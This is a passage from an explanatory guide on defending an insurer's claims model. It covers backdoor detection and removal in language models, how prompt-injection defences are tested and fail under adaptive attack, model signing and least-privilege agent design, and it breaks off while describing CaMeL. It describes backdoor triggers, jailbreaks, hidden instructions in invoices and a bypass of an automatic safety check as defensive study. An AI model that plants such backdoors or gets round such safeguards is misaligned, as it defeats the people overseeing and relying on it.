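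Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, compares the suspect with a second model that the defender believes is clean. The defender runs both on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and trains the clean model until its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each prompt, closely match the suspect's. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The defender then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures the remaining difference:

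score of a prompt = sum over layers of the distance between the two models' activations

A high score means that the suspect model does something on that prompt that the imitation did not learn. The researchers tested 5,180 prompts in 518 groups of ten. For the Harry Potter model, a group of prompts about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group, even though those prompts did not activate the backdoor. This would give a defender who did not know the trigger a good clue where to look. Across eight backdoored models, the method ranked the relevant groups well above chance.

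All the models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, and the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The choice of clean model matters a great deal. When they compared two backdoored Qwen models with a Llama model instead of another Qwen, the relevant groups largely dropped out of the top ten. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related topics that would reveal it. The insurer would also need to choose its ordinary prompts carefully. If an employee had altered 100 of its 50,000 past claims, a random sample of 10,000 would include about 20 altered ones, and the clean model might learn the backdoor too. The researchers warn that a clean result "is not a proof of absence".

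A defender who knows what a backdoor does may still fail to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the known hidden action and tried to work out triggers defined by meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Random prompting is not a reliable alternative. In a public puzzle, the trading firm Jane Street gave participants three backdoored models with 671 billion weights each. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the participant zxsimon, lists automated random prompting among the approaches that did not work.

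Defenders can also watch for a backdoor being triggered without knowing what the trigger is. They can do this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that separated imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly in controlled models. It cautions that the result may not hold for a different model family or for a backdoor trained to evade the probe.

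### ToxScreen and the list of candidates

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger searches on a larger scale in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 backdoored models from six language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, turn negative in tone, or disparage one named person. The defender in their tests has the weights and knows which behaviour it fears, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The insurer is in a similar position, since it knows it fears improper payments.

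Three searches used gradients to calculate which changes to an input would strengthen a given output, but none recovered a planted trigger. They instead found generic strings, known as jailbreaks, that made the model misbehave. Many models without backdoors are also vulnerable to jailbreaks.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random word fragments, added each in turn to about 150 prompts, and ranked the fragments by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every candidate where the trigger was meant to appear in the prompt, and a real defender can't count on being able to do either.

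How much this matters depends on the length of the trigger. One of the triggers, "pls", was a single fragment, so a defender could find it by trying every fragment in the model's vocabulary. Testing 128,000 fragments on 150 prompts each would mean generating about 19 million short answers, which takes a lot of computation but is feasible. For two-fragment triggers, there are about 16 billion candidates to test. The method looks practical for one-fragment triggers but infeasible for longer ones, unless the defender has another source of candidates, such as the recurring strings in Microsoft's scan. It does not help against the backdoor that disparaged a named person, which had no trigger word and activated whenever that person came up.

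Jailbreaks also got in the way. In one model, 97% of the random fragments changed the safety label, so it meant nothing that the trigger came first. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues found a way to filter out many of these false hits. They measured how strongly the behaviour of interest, such as refusing a harmful request, was coupled to the model's weights, first without the candidate and then with it:

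ratio = coupling with the candidate ÷ coupling without it

The planted triggers tended to bypass the refusal mechanism and so lowered the ratio, while most jailbreaks left it higher. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.8 or less removed most of the false hits and nearly none of the real triggers. However, the filter only works on candidates that somebody has already thought of.

### False alarms when backdoors are rare

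Most of a scanner's alarms can be false in use even if it performs well in a test, because tests contain many backdoored models and repositories probably contain few. If 10 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, a scanner that catches 90% of backdoored models with a false positive rate of 5% would flag 9 backdoored models and about 500 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
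| Clean | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

Only 9 of about 509 flagged models, or one in 57, have a backdoor. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's rate was that low, its makers would have to run it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had only 13 clean models.

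Scanning the flagged models again with a different tool should help. If the second scanner had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 8 backdoored and 25 clean models would still be flagged. The mistakes are probably related, however. Both scanners could flag a clean model with a strong natural trojan, because it does respond to something like a trigger.

A repository that gets 500 false alarms has to investigate all 500 and will annoy many publishers. The insurer needs only one model, so if a download triggers an alarm, it can download another, even though the chance that the first has a backdoor may be less than 2%. In this example, a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500, but most of the reassurance comes from the assumption that backdoors are rare, which nobody has verified.

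### Retraining, pruning and unlearning

The most obvious way to remove a backdoor while keeping the model is more training on good examples, but this can fail. In 2024 Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study planted backdoors in language models and then applied the standard methods of safety training: showing the models good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived all three, and the last method made them harder to detect. The backdoors that Zhang planted in pretraining also survived later training on clean data. The insurer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning on its own claims will remove a backdoor from the model it downloaded.

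More specialised training has done better. Targeted latent adversarial training, a kind of unlearning, aims to remove one behaviour from a model and keep the rest. It disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested, even though the defender did not know the trigger. This makes the 2024 result less discouraging than it first appeared, but the defender still needs some idea of which behaviour to bring out.

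Pruning means deleting weights or larger parts of a model, in the hope that the backdoor sits in a small part the model can do without. Hughes and colleagues tested this on their own models and got different results for two types of backdoor. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For a backdoor that made answers negative, pruning half of the attention heads or other components cut the success rate from 46% to about 26%, and the knowledge score again fell by about a quarter. But at 90% pruning, this second backdoor's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test. A defender who doesn't know the type of backdoor can't tell which result to expect.

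Deleting the part of a model that recognises the trigger also isn't enough to remove a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. The researchers split the models' internal activity into separate features and found some that identified the trigger almost perfectly. Those features did not necessarily control the switch, but disabling certain other features suppressed it.

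Testing a repair is difficult for a related reason. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with a success rate of up to 97%. A repaired model may therefore pass a test that uses only the trigger the scanner found, yet still respond to a related phrase.

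Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved scientific problem because removing one risks damaging the model's normal performance and nobody can be certain afterwards that the model is clean. The methods they examined can still reduce the threat.

### When to discard a model

Because removal is uncertain, replacing a model is usually better than repairing it. The more a replacement would cost, the more evidence the insurer should require before making the switch. A downloaded model that the insurer has not yet fine-tuned costs little to replace, so one unexplained alarm is enough reason to choose another, unless the scanner flags nearly everything. The new model should not derive from the same weights, because it may have the same backdoor.

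Replacing the model takes more work once it is in use, so the insurer should first check whether the suspected trigger has any effect. It can measure the trigger's attack success rate on refused claims, then repeat the test with harmless phrases of the same length, because almost any addition changes a few decisions. If the trigger produces many more approvals than the harmless phrases, the insurer should stop using the model immediately, whether the trigger is planted or natural. If it does not, the insurer can reasonably keep the model in service while staff review its proposals and someone runs a different kind of scan.

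Returning to an earlier version only helps if that version predates the tampering. If someone altered the fine-tuned weights after training, the insurer can restore the last version signed before the change. If the poison is in the past claims, every version trained on them may have the backdoor, so the insurer has to go back to the original download, remove the bad records and fine-tune again. If the download was poisoned, all of the insurer's versions are suspect and it has to start from a different model.

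The insurer should keep an offline copy of the discarded model, because a trigger recovered from it can help show where the backdoor came from. Suppose the trigger is an unusual phrase. If it appears in a hundred of the 50,000 past claims, all edited by the same employee, the claims are almost certainly the source. If it appears in none of the 50,000, the download or a later change to the weights is more likely.

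Repairing a backdoored model makes sense mainly when no clean version exists, or for the days it takes to train a replacement. During that time, the insurer should not let the repaired model approve any payment without a person's agreement.

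## Judging whether a claimed defence will hold

Backdoor scanners examine a model's files, but vendors also sell defences for models in use, mostly against prompt injection. Suppose one offers the insurer a product that it says stops 95% of attacks. It could be a filter, which searches incoming text for signs of an attack, or a guard model, a second language model that judges what goes into or comes out of the first. It could also be a hardened model, which its developer has trained to ignore hostile instructions. The insurer should ask the vendor five questions:

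1. Which attacks did the testers use?
2. Who ran the test?
3. How many attempts did an attacker get?
4. How many honest inputs did the product block at the same setting?
5. Did the testers know how the defence worked, and could they change their attacks in response?

The last answer tends to matter most. In several recent studies, defences with near-perfect scores failed once the attacker could adjust to them.

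### Which attacks the testers used

Most developers test a defence on a fixed set of attacks. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent tasks such as handling email and hides prewritten instructions in the material it reads. The tester counts how often the agent follows those instructions. This takes little effort and makes products easy to compare, but the attacks are public and stay the same. A developer can train a defence on those attacks or similar ones, and the defence may learn their wording and miss the same request phrased differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) warns that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

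The insurer should ask how many different kinds of attack a vendor's test contained, because a bigger test set is not necessarily better. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that thousands of test attacks may be rewordings of a few, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. If a vendor's 10,000 attacks are variations on 20 ideas, a filter that blocks 9,500 of them may be catching 19 ideas and missing one completely.

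It should also ask how old they are. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which introduces an automated attacker for testing models, notes that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, scoring too well for the tests to reveal much. Attacks that have beaten strong models are more informative. NIST analysed a public attack competition and found that attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around.

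How well a model resists attacks also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The insurer's model reads claim forms and repair invoices, so neither figure is much evidence of how well it would resist attacks. The vendor would have to test the product on documents like the insurer's own.

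### Who ran the test

Vendors have an interest in the results of their own tests, but even tests by outside firms can miss attacks designed for a specific product. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent that uses an automatic safety check instead of asking the user for permission. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this target that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample.

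Both results can be correct. If the firm's 720 runs were independent, the true success rate for attacks of that kind was below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the firm effectively had only 72 results, and the limit rises to about 4%. Neither limit applies to attacks unlike those in the 72 scenarios.

The insurer should ask who chose the attacks, who decided what counted as a success, and whether the testers could have published a bad result. Many testers use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Nasr and colleagues found that such judges can be unreliable, so they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

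Some independent figures now exist. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes results for 78 of them in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan says it funds these public tests itself and controls the findings. It also works with the companies it tests, and is releasing 12 benchmarks developed with Nvidia. Nvidia's model nevertheless has the worst prompt injection score that iAfrica mentions.

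### How many attempts the attacker got

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a filter that stops 95% of attempts, *p* is 0.05. The chance that at least one attack gets through is about 40% in 10 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% in 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The vendor's "95%" and a critic's "92%" could therefore describe the same filter, with the vendor counting blocked attempts and the critic counting attackers who succeed within 50 attempts.

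The best-known figure of this kind comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment with advisers from 30 countries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given 10 attempts, though success rates had been falling. The underlying prompt injection figures came from AI developers and covered major models released between April 2024 and July 2025.

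The best models have since done much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a Gray Swan test that allows 15 attempts. Anthropic published these results with its Claude Opus 5 model in July 2026. The tracker's results, which iAfrica reports, came out in December.

| Model | Date of figure | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
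|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia, open-weight) | December 2026 | 94.3% |

The test may have changed between July and December, so small differences between the two months mean little. The gap between 2% and 94% is large enough to matter. iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, so one that the insurer runs itself may be much less resistant than the best commercial services.

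Even the low figures may understate the risk. Gray Swan takes its test attacks from public competitions, so a new model probably faces many attacks written to beat older ones. An attacker who spends a month on the new model may do better.

#### When attempts are not independent

Similar attempts tend to fail together. Suppose a filter always catches 19 of 20 kinds of attack and never catches the other, so it stops 95% of attempts in a test with equal numbers of each kind. An attacker who picks one kind at random and keeps repeating it has a 5% chance of success, however many times they try, but one who tries each kind in turn is certain to succeed within 20 attempts. The formula is wrong for both attackers.

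Results for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, show how far off the formula can be. VentureBeat gives the reported rates for coding environments:

| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The formula's estimate is close at 10 attempts but much too high at 100, probably because some scenarios resisted almost every attack while others failed after a few attempts. *AutoDojo* (2026), a study of ten defences for agents, also found that attacks were much more effective on some tasks than others. An average over many tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the one task the insurer cares about.

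Other effects make repeated attempts more dangerous than the formula implies. An attacker can learn from failed attacks and reuse successful ones. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on different models. Once a fraudster's invoice gets past the insurer's filter, another invoice with the same hidden text has a much better than 5% chance of getting through, whether it comes from the fraudster or from someone they shared the text with.

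### How much honest work the product blocks

Most filters give each input a score and block those above a threshold. The vendor can catch a larger share of attacks by lowering the threshold, but this also produces more false positives. At the extreme, a filter would stop every attack by blocking every claim. At a strict setting, a filter might catch 95% of test attacks and hold up 50 of the insurer's 1,000 honest claims a day. At a looser setting, it might catch 70% and hold up five. The vendor could truthfully advertise "catches up to 95%" and "false positives as low as 0.5%", even though neither setting achieves both.

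A vendor may have little room to make a filter stricter. Nasr and colleagues found that the filters they tested already had more false positives than the other kinds of defence. Many of the attacks that got past the filters looked like ordinary business text, and catching them would have meant blocking many more harmless inputs.

The insurer can measure the filter's false positive rate on its own documents, with no attacks and no special skill. It can run the filter over last month's 30,000 or so claims and count how many it blocks. Nearly all of those claims will be honest, so the share blocked is a good estimate of the rate. If the vendor refuses such a trial, the insurer has some reason to doubt the filter.

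### Whether the testers knew the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The attacker tries something, sees how the defence responds, changes the attack and repeats. In a fixed test, the developer sees the attacks before finishing the defence, whereas in real use the attacker can study the finished product first. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how a system works. That assumption is reasonable for a commercial filter, which a criminal can usually buy or read about.

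Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences in this way. The defences included extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, filters and guard models, and checks hidden from the attacker. Some protected against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one model hardened against prompt injection, the success rate was 2% on a fixed benchmark and 96% under adaptive attack. The most resistant of four filters let 71% of attacks through, and the other three, including a commercial Google product, let through more.

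Keeping the checks secret helped only a little. Attacks on one check succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. A vendor's refusal to reveal how its filter works would therefore be a poor reason to trust it.

People were also better attackers than software. The researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively beat every defence, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. The comparison was uneven, since hundreds of people were competing with one program. Still, a vendor who has run only automated tests has not tested its defence against the strongest available attackers.

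The study doesn't show which defence is best, because the researchers used different benchmarks for different defences. They also gave the attackers generous computing resources and did not set out to measure how much effort it takes to break each defence. The twelve defences are not a random sample of what is on sale, because the researchers chose them themselves.

Later work supports this. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to hijack an agent without its user noticing. Attacks succeeded against every model. *AutoDojo* tested its ten defences with attacks that adapt automatically. On one agent, five of the defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more often against four of them. The exception was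 Progent, which restricts what an agent's tools may do.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar divide when an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held used ordinary program code to check each response before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But a program can check for a known secret unusually easily. The insurer could write code that rejects any payment above the policy limit, but not code that recognises every payment a fair-minded claims handler would refuse.

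*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that it is too early to trust defences that sit outside the model and control an agent's actions, because developers have tested most of them on fixed benchmarks. The earlier filters got their near-perfect scores on the same kind of test.

### Why these defences are still immature

Language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares this problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, such as a name box, and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so the database can never treat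 the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next fragment from all the text so far. Developers can mark some text as data and train the model not to follow instructions in it, which makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee that the model will never follow them. For this reason, David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI has also acknowledged that it may never be fully solved.

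The Decoder's headline refers to a result that seems to point the other way. In Anthropic's own software, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser test scenarios. This is real progress, but the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% even if the 129 were a random sample of browser attacks, and attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

Correct behaviour is also hard to define. A programmer can state exactly what a sorting program should do and test whether it does. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is still difficult to specify a general-purpose model's desired behaviour precisely enough for it to behave reliably across the wide range of real uses. For example, many repair invoices contain a line such as "please pay the garage directly", which is an instruction in untrusted text that the insurer often should follow. Ignoring all instructions in attachments would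 break the system, so someone has to specify which ones are legitimate.

Attackers may also have a cost advantage. Bengio and colleagues see some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. Their main example is the backdoor planted with 250 documents, which is fairly weak evidence because writing the documents is only part of the attacker's work. It is easier to accept that attackers have a basic advantage because they need only one attack that works, while a defender has to deal with every kind.

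Many published defences also depend on things that real defenders don't have. Some backdoor scanners need a clean version of the suspect model, and some checks for poisoned data need a sample already known to be clean. If the insurer knew which of its 50,000 claims were clean, it could train on those and would have little need for the check. Less obviously, a filter trained on known attacks depends on future attacks resembling past ones.

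#### What a formal guarantee covers

A few defences come with a mathematical proof, which no adaptive attacker can overcome as long as the attack stays within its terms. Vassilev and colleagues discuss randomized smoothing, which protects image classifiers against evasion. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the answer that the classifier gives most often. If that answer wins a share *p* of the copies, no change to the image smaller than *R* can alter the result, where:

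*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value, where colour values run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The guarantee covers only very small changes to an image. Turning a single pixel from black to white alters its three colour values by 1 each, a change of size √3, or about 1.73, which is already too large. Attaching a photograph of somebody else's damaged car to a claim is a much larger change, so the guarantee does not cover that either. More noise would increase *R*, the size of change covered, but the classifier would also make more mistakes on ordinary images.

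Vassilev and colleagues also describe formal verification, which proves properties of a network directly but takes too much computation for large models. If a vendor offers the insurer a "provably secure" product, the insurer should ask for the exact statement the vendor has proved and compare it with what a fraudulent claimant can do.

### What an imperfect filter is worth

Supporters of filters reply that a filter is useful even if an expert can bypass it, because most attackers are not experts and some will give up if attacks become slower or more expensive. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, describing detectors as useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

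There is decent evidence that safeguards make attacks take more effort. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the harder one. In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models, and only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke a safeguard at least once. Both results come mainly from people trying to misuse a model directly, so they are indirect evidence of how well safeguards stop instructions hidden in an invoice.

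Figures for prompt injection are more mixed. VentureBeat reports that added safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 48 on average to succeed, instead of 14. Repeated attempts undo much of this benefit. When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the success rate over 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The two results involve different models and settings, but they are consistent with filters mostly delaying a determined attacker.

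How useful a delay is depends on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt. A claimant has to give the insurer a name, a policy number and a bank account, so failures are risky if someone looks into them. Suppose the insurer investigates a claimant after three blocked claims and accepts no more in the meantime. If its filter stops 95% of independent attempts, a fraudster has about a 14% chance of success (1 − 0.95³), compared with 92% for someone who can try 50 times unnoticed. David C similarly recommends logging enough to spot failed attempts, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

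This advantage disappears if the fraudster can practise somewhere else. Anyone can download the insurer's open-weight model, and if the vendor sells the same filter to the public, a fraudster can rehearse on a private copy until an invoice gets through and then submit it once. Once one person has found an attack, others can also reuse it without repeating the search. A filter set up for the insurer alone, with limits on how often anyone can query it, would be harder to rehearse against, although the experiment with hidden checks suggests that secrecy adds only modest protection.

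The insurer can therefore reasonably buy the filter if stopping careless attackers is worth the price and the false positives, but it should plan the rest of the system as if a skilled attacker will get past the filter. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer vendors who can explain how their product reduces the risk. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation could not tolerate the remaining risk.

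## Limiting access to data, models and tools

If a skilled attacker gets past the filter, the damage depends on what the access controls let them reach. An attacker trying to get the insurer's money would meet controls on write access to the data, training and publication, access to the weights, and the running model's tools, roughly in that order.

### Write access to training data and documents

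The insurer's exposure inventory lists six employees who can edit past claims and 40 who can edit the document store, but few of them need to. Handlers have to correct open claims, but hardly anyone needs to rewrite a claim settled three years ago. The insurer can make settled claims read-only and have staff add corrections as new entries. Before training, it can copy the 50,000 claims to a location that the training program can read but no employee can edit. An employee who wanted to plant a trigger phrase would then have to do it while each claim was open, under a personal login.

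The document store needs a different arrangement because letters from outsiders go into it every day. Most of the 40 employees file only documents that each concern a single claim. The insurer can give each claim its own folder and let the model search only that folder and a small shared collection of policy wordings and price lists. A malicious invoice could then distort the proposal on its own claim, but not on others. Two or three employees could maintain the shared collection.

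Tight limits cause delays. A handler who finds an error in a price list has to ask one of the editors to correct it, and may borrow a colleague's login if the answer takes a week. When staff share logins, the record no longer reliably shows who changed what, so the insurer needs enough editors to cover holidays and illness.

### Training, publication and the weights

Someone who can start a training run can choose its data, and someone who can publish a model can replace a good one with a bad one. The insurer can split these jobs so that one employee starts the run, another approves the result, and an automated account copies the approved files to the server. The copying has to wait for the approval. In the Amazon Q case, an automated process put the attacker's code into an official release once it was in the repository.

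Permission to change the model's weights needs the tightest limit, because a change as small as the one in Microsoft's backdoor experiment can be enough to create a backdoor. The server that runs the claims model only needs to read the weight files, and employees don't need to edit them by hand because each new version comes from a new training run.

Read access also matters because the fine-tuned model reflects the insurer's past claims, unlike the original open-weight model, which anyone can download. A fraudster with a copy of the fine-tuned model could rehearse more accurately than on the original, and might be able to extract claimants' personal details. Developers can test the model without holding its files by sending queries through a server that logs and limits them.

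### Model files that run code when opened

Restricting who can change a model file doesn't protect an organisation that downloads a file that is already malicious. Many models come as pickle files, which use the Python programming language's standard method of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, such as "create a list", "put these numbers in it" and "call this function", and the function can be one that runs commands on the computer. Opening a malicious file can therefore run an attacker's command while still loading a working model.

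Safer file formats leave out the instructions. A safetensors file, for example, contains an index with the name, size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to execute. Some programs can also open pickle files in a weights-only mode, which blocks unapproved function calls. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) recommends both approaches and says they rarely have significant downsides.

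A safe format only makes the weights safe to load. Some models also come with extra code or installation scripts, which can contain malware regardless of the weights' format. The fake OpenAI page included instructions to run a script. The insurer can refuse models that need extra code, and open new downloads on an isolated machine that holds no passwords. None of these measures affects a backdoor, which consists of ordinary numbers and loads like any other part of the model.

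### What a valid signature proves

A hash reveals whether a file has changed, but an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash posted next to it. Digital signatures address this because the publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can alter the model and compute new hashes, but can't sign them as the publisher.

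A model consists of many files, so CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, recommends one signature for the whole set:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file, including the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. The publisher puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest, and signs it.
3. The user checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.
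4. The user computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

If any hash differs, the user should not load the model. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for these steps. It handles models of any format and size.

The identity check in step 3 is easy to neglect. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the user to enter the identity that should have signed the model. But whoever ran the fake OpenAI page could have signed its files under the page's own name, and the check would have succeeded for anyone who entered that name.

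A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is unpoisoned. If the insurer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned claims and then signs it, every later signature check will pass because nobody has changed the files since. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

An insider could tamper with the weights between the end of training and publication, so CoSAI recommends signing the model at the end of training and again at publication. Users should check the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, each time they load it. Publishers can also sign statements about the training data or test results. A signed statement may still be false, but the signature identifies who made it, so users can stop trusting that signer.

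### Least privilege for a running model

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task requires them. Ordinary programs are easier to restrict. A payroll program does the same job every month, so its developers know which files it needs, whereas an agent may get a new kind of task at any time.

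*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels at which developers can restrict an agent. For the insurer, they might look like this:

| Level | What the developer restricts | Possible limit for the claims model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the model can see | Claim search, price lookup and payment proposals, but no email |
| Calls | When it may use a tool | No proposal until it has retrieved the claim |
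| Arguments | Which values it may put into a call | An amount below a ceiling |
| Data | How much a tool returns | The current claimant's file, without bank details |
| Delegation | What it may pass on to another agent | A translation agent gets one letter and no tools |

Permission to read should be separate from permission to write. An insurer's claims model has to read policy wordings, but if it could also edit them, malicious instructions in an invoice might cause it to change a wording that it would rely on in later claims.

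Credentials should expire quickly. If the claims model's access token works for only ten minutes and one claim, a thief can do little with it, whereas a token that covers every claim and never expires stays useful until somebody notices the theft. Short lifetimes don't help much if the attacker still controls the machine that requests new tokens.

An agent's spending limits should apply to the total as well as to each payment, because an attacker can repeat a small payment many times. The same applies to paid services the agent uses, such as computing time.

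Some permissions are much more dangerous in combination. If an agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can communicate with outsiders, an attacker can hide instructions in the text that make the agent look up the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three permissions prevents this attack. The claims model has to read attachments and needs some private data, so the insurer should remove its ability to contact outsiders. A separate program can write to claimants, using fixed templates and the address on file. The insurer must also remove the model's web access, because a search query or a request for an image can carry a policy number to an outside server.

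Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested how well four language models managed their own privileges, using 500 attacks on each model in each of two kinds of agent. On average, attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose one step at a time and 79.05% when it wrote a plan first. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they were better at following complex instructions, including the attacker's. The attacks were carefully crafted, so these rates don't measure everyday risk, but they are a good reason not to rely on a model to limit its own use of data and tools.

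### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Even with few tools, an agent can misuse the ones it has if the same model reads hostile text and chooses the tool calls. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides these jobs between two language models. Suppose a claims handler asks the system to read a repair invoice and propose paying its total to the policyholder. Following the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the system would work like this:

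1. A planning model receives the handler's request and a description of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program: fetch the invoice, extract the total, look up the policyholder's account, propose the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a value from the invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. This quarantined model returns the value in a fixed form, such as a number.
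4. The interpreter labels the value with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits the labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, a piece of code that checks the values and their labels and then allows or blocks the call.

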